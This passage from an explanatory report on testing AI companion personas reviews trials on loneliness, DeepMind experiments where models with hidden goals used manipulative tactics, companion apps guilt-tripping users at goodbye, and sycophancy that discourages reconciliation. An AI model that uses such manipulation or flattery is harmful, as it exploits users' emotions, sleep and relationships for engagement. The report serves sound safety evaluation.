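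Kirk and colleagues see the same mistake in model training. Developers often ask people which replies they prefer in brief conversations, when warmth is most appealing, and train the model to produce more of what people chose. A company could run a careful month-long trial and then undo the benefit by tuning the persona on ratings from single conversations.

### Comparing a chatbot with life without one

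Neither trial shows whether people would have been better off without the chatbot. The closest evidence is Kirk and colleagues' comparison of their month-long users with people who had one session. Emotional health was no different among those who had discussed emotional topics for a month, but slightly better among those who had debated policy. They suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something better, but the comparison can't establish this because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. The improvement for policy debates is also hard to interpret, because the estimate of 0.09 standard deviations lies near the bottom of its published range of 0.08 to 0.25, and one of these figures may be a misprint.

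In a much larger French trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial had 12,365 participants, and those assigned to the conversations rated them as pleasant.

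*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers' plan, gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Conversations might help people work through their concerns and get on better with others, or they might replace human company and encourage people to dwell on problems. The results favour the second account. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation might reinforce grievances and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

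The trial's results are hard to apply to a particular persona. Participants chose their own tool and the researchers never saw the conversations, so nobody knows whether a warm or neutral manner made things worse. More importantly, the instruction to talk about personal matters every day could itself have had an effect. People who spent a month writing about their worries in a notebook might also have become sadder. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a real average harm could still be too small for most individuals to notice.

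A smaller trial, by Li, Folk and colleagues, did include a journaling group. According to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student they didn't know, or writing a short journal entry. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to listen actively, validate emotions and express care, so its persona was much like the warm companion's.

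The chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did, and talking to it reduced negative mood. But according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person were less lonely after two weeks. They were also the most likely to continue after the study ended. Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students were more likely to respond with care to a person than to a chatbot. This is plausible, although the prospect of meeting a fellow student in person may also have helped.

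In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked with a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The companion had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships. This suggests recording that perception early in a trial, although the result can't show that the perception caused the effects.

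### Where the trials agree and conflict

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Effect on loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Text, neutral voice and engaging voice | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Five levels of warmth | No detectable difference |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 21 days | Companion and word games | No significant overall effect on social health |
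| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student and journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Personal AI conversations and usual habits | Worse with the conversations |

None of these trials found that weeks of talking to a chatbot made people less lonely than the alternative. The French trial found harm and the word-game trial didn't, but the two results may be compatible. With 183 people, the word-game trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the French trial was designed to detect.

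The null results on personas also don't rule out harm, because comparing two personas can't reveal a loss of wellbeing that both cause. The group without a companion may therefore be the most informative part of the company's trial for measuring wellbeing, even though it can't show which persona to choose.

The findings on attachment are harder to reconcile. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of voice on emotional dependence, while Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased separation distress and several related measures. A voice can be expressive even when reading out a recipe, but the relationship-seeking models in Kirk's trial asked about the user's life and talked about their own. Most people gave the lowest answers on Fang's dependence scale, which left little room to detect a difference between groups, whereas answers to Kirk's question about sadness covered the whole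 range from 0 to 100. Kirk's trial also had larger groups, with about 800 people on each side of its main comparison, against about 330 for each voice in Fang's.

My guess is that the measures explain a good deal of it. A trial that used both measures on the same people could cheaply show whether they do.

The trials weakly support the idea that personal topics are worse for people than impersonal ones. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had emotional conversations for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, and relied on the chatbot more. The French trial is consistent with this, though it had no group assigned to impersonal conversations. Fang and colleagues first reported slightly more loneliness with personal topics, but the later version of their paper reported no significant effect. A company testing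 an evening companion should let people talk about their own lives, because a trial built around pleasant, impersonal topics might make the companion look safer than it is.

All the trials used general adult or student samples. People who are grieving, isolated or ill may respond differently, and most of these studies would include too few of them to affect the average.

### A year of surveys

Loneliness may take longer than a month to change. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the researchers surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, asking how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months and how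 emotionally isolated they had felt. At each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

Repeated surveys can show which change tends to come first. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and people who increased their use tended to report more isolation in the following survey. This would be a vicious circle, with loneliness and chatbot use each increasing the other.

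The evidence that loneliness predicts later chatbot use is firmer than the evidence that chatbot use predicts later loneliness. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question and social connection with a broader, more stable measure. On both, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. But on the broader measure, using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

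The order of events also doesn't prove that one caused another. Someone whose friends are drifting away may start talking to a chatbot in spring and feel isolated by summer, but would have felt isolated anyway. The researchers asked about events such as moving house and breaking up, but a gradual change like this would be easy to miss. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and those who left may have been lonelier or busier than those who stayed.

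The same two-way link complicates studies that treat loneliness purely as a result of chatbot use. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, examined loneliness as a step between different kinds of use and wellbeing. It separated conversation and advice from programming and translation, a useful distinction because translating emails has little in common with talking to a companion. But if loneliness also leads people to start conversations with ChatGPT, a model that includes only the effect of use on loneliness will count some existing loneliness as an effect of the chatbot.

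The company can't delay a release for a year to repeat such a study, but it can ask trial participants for permission to survey them again after six months and a year. Their access will have ended by then, so these surveys would mostly show whether a few weeks with a warm chatbot had changed how people look for companionship. To learn the effects of a year of use, the company would have to follow its first customers, ideally comparing them with people who wanted the app but had to wait for it.

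## Testing whether a persona manipulates its users

The month-long trials measured how people felt and how attached they became, but a company can't determine from those results whether its persona manipulates anyone. If users of the warm companion go to bed later, they may be enjoying themselves. Since people may enjoy being manipulated or fail to notice it, the company needs an experiment that varies the suspected influence, keeps everything else the same and records what people decide.

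Research on sycophancy shows that users' approval can be misleading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel they'd had. The chatbot either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Both groups called their chatbot "objective" and "fair" about equally often.

### Designing the experiment

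Suppose the woman in the example has quarrelled with her sister and talks to the companion about it. The company wants to know whether the warm version makes her less willing to call her sister, and whether the companion telling her "I'll miss you" keeps her up.

A study could randomly assign people to the warm companion, the neutral companion or a page of written advice. The page shows how much information alone changes people's minds. A fourth group should have the warm companion with only the line suspected of manipulating users removed, because the warm and neutral versions differ in hundreds of sentences and a difference in their effects wouldn't show which sentence was responsible.

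Before the conversation, each person rates from 0 to 100 how much she thinks she was in the right and how likely she is to call, and says when she plans to go to bed. She answers the same questions again afterwards. A few questions on unrelated subjects help hide the purpose of the test.

The participant can change her opinion without consequences, so the test should also include choices that affect her. The company could let her spend part of her bonus on another month with the companion, or offer her the chance to message her sister right away. Leaving the conversation also counts as such a choice, as long as nobody is paying her to stay.

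Next, the researcher asks the user what she noticed, starting with an open question such as "Was it trying to get you to do anything?" People can recognise flattery when someone asks them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones. But the two kinds of chatbot were very different, and flattery is easier to rate on a form than to notice in the middle of a quarrel.

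Finally, the researcher debriefs the participant, explaining what the companion did and why, to correct any false impression. The researcher can also collect data by asking whether she minds and whether she wants to change her choice. A week later, the researcher can use a short survey to find out whether she called.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that used much of this design, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three topics. Participants considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, divided money between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two fictional dietary supplements.

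About a third of participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of these people, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while for the other half it had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

Every participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser at no cost, and could also give up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. The charities and the investment market were fictitious, which participants learned only in a debriefing that ended with a compulsory quiz.

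The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. "Changed sides" covers only people who at first disagreed with the side the cards or the model favoured.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
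| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most persuasive about investments and least persuasive about health. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually convincing. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

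The effects on spending were smaller than those on opinion, and only the effect on investment was statistically significant. Even that effect is ambiguous, because people invested the bonus in whatever mix of funds they had chosen, and the conversation may just have made them more confident in their plan.

These figures don't measure the effect of an ordinary persona. Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, and the cards were one-sided too, so nobody had a balanced conversation. A company should test its companion with the instructions it will have after release. It could also include a version told to manipulate, to check that the test works. If even that version changes nobody's choices, the test is probably too weak to detect a subtler influence.

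The company should also run the test in the countries where it plans to sell the companion. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text, and they list companionship among the settings that still need study. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, adds that behaviour in these controlled conditions does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Google DeepMind has published the study materials, which a company can adapt.

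### Counting tactics and measuring their effects

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) from its efficacy (how far it changes what people believe or do). In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. However, the two versions changed the minds of almost the same share of people.

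Outside the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate changed more people's choice of supplement and more often strengthened a preference that investors already had (49% against 42%). More tactics may explain these results, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell. The safest conclusion is that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy.

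People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Researchers would have to assign the tactic at random to find out whether it backfires.

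Counting manipulative tactics is also difficult. The researchers used a second model as a grader, which was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of borderline ones. When simulated users replaced the participants, the share of replies with a tactic rose to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without them, more than double the rates with people.

Public benchmarks measure propensity too. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for dark patterns, a term from software design for features that steer users into doing things they didn't mean to do. Its 660 prompts are written to elicit six kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy and attempts to keep users engaged. The researchers ran it on 14 models and used another model to grade the answers. A company could run both companions through such a benchmark in an afternoon to find tactics worth testing on people.

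### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A user's goodbye is a natural place to look for manipulation, because she has just said she wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and long conversations were more likely to contain one.

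They then audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, contained none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included implying that the companion would suffer and hinting that the user would miss something.

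The researchers tested whether such replies keep people talking by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra minutes but didn't mention this beforehand, so nobody stayed for the money. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

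| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
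| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye did, though not because people were enjoying themselves. Hinting at something more to say kept people by making them curious, while the other replies tended to make them angry enough to answer back. One participant told the companion, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". About three quarters of those who replied repeated that they wanted to go, and many were polite.

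People stayed longest when the persona hinted that it had something more to say. Those who read this hint rated it as more manipulative than others rated the plain goodbye, but they apparently didn't mind and were no more inclined to quit the app. A company that relied on complaints or cancellations to detect manipulation would remove the needy line and keep the hint, which had a larger effect.

The plea not to leave, which is the line closest to "I'll miss you", added 26 seconds on average. That is a short delay, and some of it was the time it takes to type a courteous answer. However, these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but they didn't test the plea this way. Guilt probably depends more on a relationship than curiosity does, so the result for the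 plea may not apply to someone who has confided in a companion for six weeks.

To test whether the warm companion's goodnight keeps users talking, the company could study people who have already used it for several weeks. Each evening, the app would choose at random between "Goodnight" and "Goodnight, I'll miss you", then record when the user stopped talking. Comparing each user's own evenings controls for differences in when people usually go to bed. This method would miss guilt that builds up over weeks and affects all evenings equally, so some users should get the same goodnight every evening.

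### How agreement changes people's judgement

A persona can also influence people by agreeing with them. In the published version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026), 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had already sided against the person they were playing. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

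People who discussed their own conflict with the agreeable version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the chatbot slightly more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on judgement and willingness to repair were larger in the imagined disputes. When people wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one.

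One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply, and a warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. The harm seems to come from the agreement, but warmth and agreement can be hard to separate in practice. Kirk and colleagues' steered model became much more sycophantic as they made it warmer, so a company that wants a friendly companion should check how often each version takes the user's side. When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less than when they were told the same words came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

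The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral version. One chatbot approved and the other disapproved, so the difference in their effects could come from flattery, criticism or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't include one because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral version, by having a second model remove validating language from the replies. Among the study's 1,099 participants, people who had used the sycophantic version for one conversation about a conflict blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. This result suggests that disapproval may have caused much of the effect in the earlier experiments, although the questions were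 different.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a different effect over time. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before but found it less rewarding, apparently because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. If the effect is real, a companion could weaken the woman's relationship with her sister even if it never discouraged a call.

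*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the usual fears about manipulation. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing, sharing money and forecasting share prices. Each person said which way they were leaning, then made a decision, either with or without talking to a chatbot first. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people with opposite leanings apart.

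Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn something from the answer. Talking to the chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot even more sycophantic, the two sides converged less but didn't move further apart.

These results may be compatible with the ones on personal conflicts. A chatbot can offer useful information about investing that the user hasn't considered, but its only information about her sister is what she has told it. When it flatters her about a conflict with her sister, she can't easily discount the flattery because the answer contains no other information she could use.

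Findings also differ on whether people want more sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt best understood by it and found it easy to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which already flattered them. People may like some validation but tire of more, much as participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial preferred moderate warmth to maximum warmth. A company can't rely on users' preferences to keep flattery at a harmless level, as OpenAI found with the ChatGPT update it withdrew.

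### Manipulative design in games

Game designers have argued about these tactics for longer. In 2013 Zagal, Björk and Lewis defined a dark pattern in games as one that a designer intentionally uses to give players negative experiences that are against their interests and that they probably haven't agreed to. They sorted the patterns by what the player loses.

Some of these patterns take up players' time. In "playing by appointment", for example, crops wither unless the player returns at set times. Others cost money, for instance by charging players to skip a stretch that the designer made tedious on purpose. A third group uses players' friendships, for instance by rewarding players for recruiting friends or by sending messages in their names.

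A companion that says it waited up all evening makes a user feel she has missed an appointment. One that becomes distant until she upgrades is charging her to fix a problem it created. The company can use the list to write test situations, but it should drop the requirement of intent, which doesn't fit a language model well.

The best-studied case is loot boxes, random rewards that players pay for before finding out what they are. In 2018 Zendle and Cairns surveyed 7,422 players and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. The survey couldn't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them, but the company profits from players with gambling problems either way. In a later analysis by Close and colleagues, the top 5% of buyers accounted for about half of the spending, and spending was related to gambling problems,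 not to income.

Studios' own tests can make this worse. Many use A/B tests, which randomly give live players one of two versions and compare the results. If the studio measures revenue per player and a few people provide half of it, the test will favour whichever version makes those few spend more, even if most players dislike it. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Epic Games had used internal testing to make the cancel and refund options in *Fortnite* harder to find. Epic agreed to pay $245 million to settle the wider case over unwanted charges.

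In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the message "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people in the conversation longest and did not make them more likely to say they would quit. A companion company that A/B tested for session length would therefore probably choose it. To guard against this, the company should analyze its heaviest users separately and shouldn't count time after a goodbye as a success.

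The comparison with loot boxes has limits. A player can see the price of a box and add up what they have spent, but a companion's user also gives up sleep and attention, which are harder to count. And a persona's tactics are part of ordinary conversation, so a company can't remove them as cleanly as a loot box.

### Persuasion, kindness and manipulation

People influence one another's feelings all the time, and much of it is welcome. A host who says "You're leaving already?" at the door is usually just being polite. De Freitas and colleagues count the same question from an AI companion as manipulation because the companion asks it just after the user says she is leaving, and because companies have a financial interest in keeping her.

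Some users of companion apps may want the drama, which is a fair objection to the highest rates in the audit. On three of the apps, including the two with the highest rates, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A user may have picked a possessive vampire because she wants him to grab her arm, and a defender of the apps could argue that calling this manipulation treats fiction as deception. The objection applies less well to Replika, which presents itself as a single caring companion and used such tactics in 31% of its replies. Users who choose a jealous character also haven't necessarily agreed to be kept up until one in the morning.

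Validation divides users in the same way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them, including worries that constant agreement leads people to cut off friends. Other users valued the support, and some compared it to established principles of psychotherapy. But a therapist can accept that a client is hurt without saying that her sister was wrong. A warm companion could do the same, and Cheng and colleagues' finding on tone suggests it could do so without sounding colder.

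Manipulation is harder to judge when it is well meant. Suppose a companion persona tells a user, "I'll be sad if you don't get some sleep", and she goes to bed. King contrasts using facts to help people choose in their own interest with exploiting their vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices, and the persona's remark fits neither description. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person by how it works, whatever the result, so they would presumably object to the remark. Many people would find it absurd to complain about a fib that got them a night's rest. The objection is stronger for a product than for a friend, because a company that learns false sadness changes behaviour can later use it to sell subscriptions.

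A persona's influence can be troubling even when everything it says is true. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the model told not to deceive was nearly as persuasive about policies and investments as the one told to manipulate. It may have made only honest arguments, but participants didn't know it had a side. A company testing a persona could measure how much this secrecy matters by telling half of its participants what the persona is designed to achieve. If the persona influences only the participants who weren't told, its influence depends on secrecy.

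An experiment can show how much the disagreement between these views matters in a particular case, though it can't decide which is right. The company can replace "I'll miss you" with something true and equally friendly, such as "Goodnight, I hope tomorrow is easier". If users sleep just as well and like the companion just as much, the company loses nothing by dropping the false line. It can also compare what each user did with what she said beforehand that she wanted, and ask her after the debriefing whether she minds. The researcher should avoid the word "manipulation" when asking, since few people would say they approve of manipulation, and someone fond of the companion may defend it whatever it did.

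A company has good evidence of manipulation if people who meant to be in bed by eleven stay up until midnight only when the companion says it will miss them, and are annoyed to learn why they stayed. This is true even if they all gave the conversation five stars. If a user had already planned a late night, knew the companion was only pretending, and laughs when the researcher explains the line, there is little to object to except that the line was false.

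## Choosing how many people to test and protecting them

If a company tests a persona that says "I'll miss you" on too few people, it may fail to detect the harm and release the persona to everyone. But each additional participant is another person the persona might hurt. The company therefore needs enough participants to answer its question, and it needs to look after them.

### What thirty untroubled users prove

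Suppose 30 people use the warm companion for six weeks and none becomes dependent on it. If p is the true share of users who become dependent, the chance of seeing no cases among 30 people is (1 − p)³⁰. At a true rate of 5%, that chance is 21%, so finding no cases would not be surprising. At 10%, it is about 4%.

When a test finds no cases of harm, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the true rate at the value that would give this result only 5% of the time. For n people, that limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of 100 patients without an adverse event, whose true risk could still be as high as 3%, and restricts the rule to samples of at least 30. If none of 30 companion users becomes dependent, the limit is 10%, which could mean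 100,000 dependent people in an app with a million users.

Serious cases are probably much rarer. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a test of 30 people has about a 4% chance of including at least one such user (1 − 0.9985³⁰). For a 95% chance, the company would need about 2,000 people (ln(0.05)/ln(0.9985)).

| True share of people affected | Chance of at least one case among 8 people | Among 30 | Among 2,000 |
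|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.15% | 1% | 4% | 95% |

The 0.15% is a rough figure, and a companion app probably attracts a larger share of users who want a bond than ChatGPT does. Some problems are rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at that rate a company would need to test about 4,300 people for a 95% chance of including one person with those signs.

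The top row of the table shows why game studios can manage with eight players. If a badly marked door stops one player in three, at least one of eight will almost certainly get stuck. The researcher can also see why the player is stuck, so a single case may be enough to justify moving the door, whether it would have stopped 20% of players or 40%.

If a participant sleeps badly after talking to an AI companion, the cause may be something else, such as a new job or a sick child. The company can only tell whether the persona contributed by comparing how often this happens in groups that used different versions. A small test is still a good way to find lines that upset or confuse people, which the company should fix before it recruits thousands of participants.

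### Comparing the warm and neutral versions

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, one additional person in 23 showed falling liking and rising wanting with the warm versions, from a base of about 21%. To find out how many people it would take to detect such a rise, the company can use the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

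The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. One in 23 is 4.35 percentage points, so p₁ is 0.21 and p₂ is about 0.2535. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.166 + 0.189) / 0.00189, which is a little under 1,500 people in each group.

Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people on each side of this comparison. By the same formula, their power to detect a rise of this size was about 54%. Low power also tends to exaggerate the effects that trials find, because only the larger estimates reach significance, so the true figure could easily be smaller. If it were one person in 46, the company would need about 5,700 people per group.

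A study needs fewer people to detect a difference in average scores than a difference in how often a rare harm occurs. If scores for separation distress have a standard deviation of 30 points, about 390 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 6 points. Detecting a rise in a harm's rate from 0.15% to 0.3% would take about 15,700 people per group, more than the whole French trial of personal AI conversations. Few companies will run a trial that large before release, so it makes sense to count more common problems that may precede the rare ones, such as lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down on use.

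All these figures are for people who finish. Kirk and colleagues kept 1,820 of the 2,028 people who entered their trial. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and 981 completed it. To finish with 3,000 people in two groups, a company would have to enrol about 3,300 at the first rate and 7,800 at the second. The second trial lost some people because its rules excluded anyone who missed three daily tasks in a row or sent too few messages. Those rules make sense for measuring the effect of regular use, but they would also remove someone who stopped talking to the chatbot because it upset her.

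A third group without a companion brings the total to 4,500. Participant payments alone would come to $450,000 at the $100 that Fang and colleagues paid each person who finished. A company that can't afford this could run a smaller trial and report which harms it was too small to detect.

### Recruiting people at higher risk

The company can learn more from the same number of people by recruiting more of those it has reason to worry about. Suppose 10% of its likely customers are very lonely, but they make up half of the 1,000 people it tests. By week 6, 12% of the lonely people and 2% of the others are regularly losing sleep. The raw average is 7%, but weighting each group by its share of likely customers gives an estimate of 3%.

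To correct this, the company gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of customers divided by its share of the sample. Each lonely person gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and everyone else gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%.

The unequal weights reduce precision somewhat. In this example, the weighted average is about as precise as one from 860 people chosen at random. But the company has 500 lonely participants instead of about 100, which shrinks its margin of error for them from about 6 percentage points to 3. It should report their 12% alongside the overall 3%.

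The weights are only as accurate as the estimate that 10% of customers are very lonely. An unreleased app has no customers, so the company has to guess from a survey of its waiting list or of people who use similar apps. It should repeat the calculation with other plausible shares. If 30% of customers are very lonely, for example, the average rises to 5%.

### Correcting for many outcomes

A persona trial may measure mood, sleep, loneliness, dependence and a dozen other outcomes. If the company tests 20 independent outcomes and the persona affects none of them, the chance that at least one result reaches p < 0.05 is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

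The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by m, the number of tests. It is strict, and a trial meant to detect harm shouldn't miss too many real effects. A milder method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those the researchers accept. The researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on. They accept the finding with the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, along with all findings that have smaller p-values.

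Kirk and colleagues corrected most of their results for false discoveries, but reported uncorrected p-values for the three comparisons behind their dependency figures. These were 0.002 for warmth combined with emotional topics, 0.015 for emotional topics alone and 0.025 for warmth alone. With a Bonferroni correction, each would have to be below 0.017, so the result for warmth alone, the one about personas, would fail. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the limits are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, so all three pass, but with two-sided tests the result for warmth alone would be right at the limit.

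A company can avoid much of this by naming two or three main harms in a public plan before the trial and treating any other findings as leads to follow up. The plan also stops the company from measuring 20 outcomes and publishing only the 15 that look reassuring. Both month-long trials registered their plans in advance.

### Ethics review and consent

An ethics board, a committee independent of the researchers, decides whether the knowledge a study might produce justifies its risks. It should also check the sample size, because a study too small to answer its question exposes people to risk needlessly.

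Kirk and colleagues got ethics approval through the UK AI Security Institute's review process and from a University of Oxford committee. OpenAI and MIT used WCG, an outside commercial board. In the United States, federal rules on ethics review mainly cover federally funded research and studies of drugs and medical devices, so a private company testing a chatbot's personality often has no legal duty to get ethics review. It can hire a commercial board, but these boards depend on fees from the companies they review. Including a clinician and someone who has used companion apps among the reviewers would help.

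Participants need to know enough to decide whether to take part, but they will behave differently if they know the trial is testing whether a goodnight message keeps them up. The company can tell them everything that might affect their decision without revealing its hypothesis. In the consent form, it would explain that people will use different versions of a companion or none, that some people become attached to such apps, and that access may fail without notice and will eventually end. It would also disclose that staff may read conversations and that researchers are withholding some details until the trial ends.

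Warning people that a study conceals something doesn't necessarily ruin the result, though it may make them suspicious. In a 2010 experiment on pain relief, Martin and Katz told some participants that the study would mislead them about part of the procedure, and their placebo response was about as strong as that of the other participants. Once participants learn what the company concealed, they should be able to withdraw their data.

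Researchers need separate permission to use participants' conversations, because people tell a companion things they wouldn't put on a questionnaire. Fang and colleagues asked for explicit consent to obtain and analyse the conversations, and OpenAI removed identifying details from the text and audio before passing them to MIT.

### Monitoring participants and deciding when to stop

A trial of this size will probably include people in crisis, whatever the persona does. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate held for 3,000 companion users in a trial, the company should expect four or five such people in any week.

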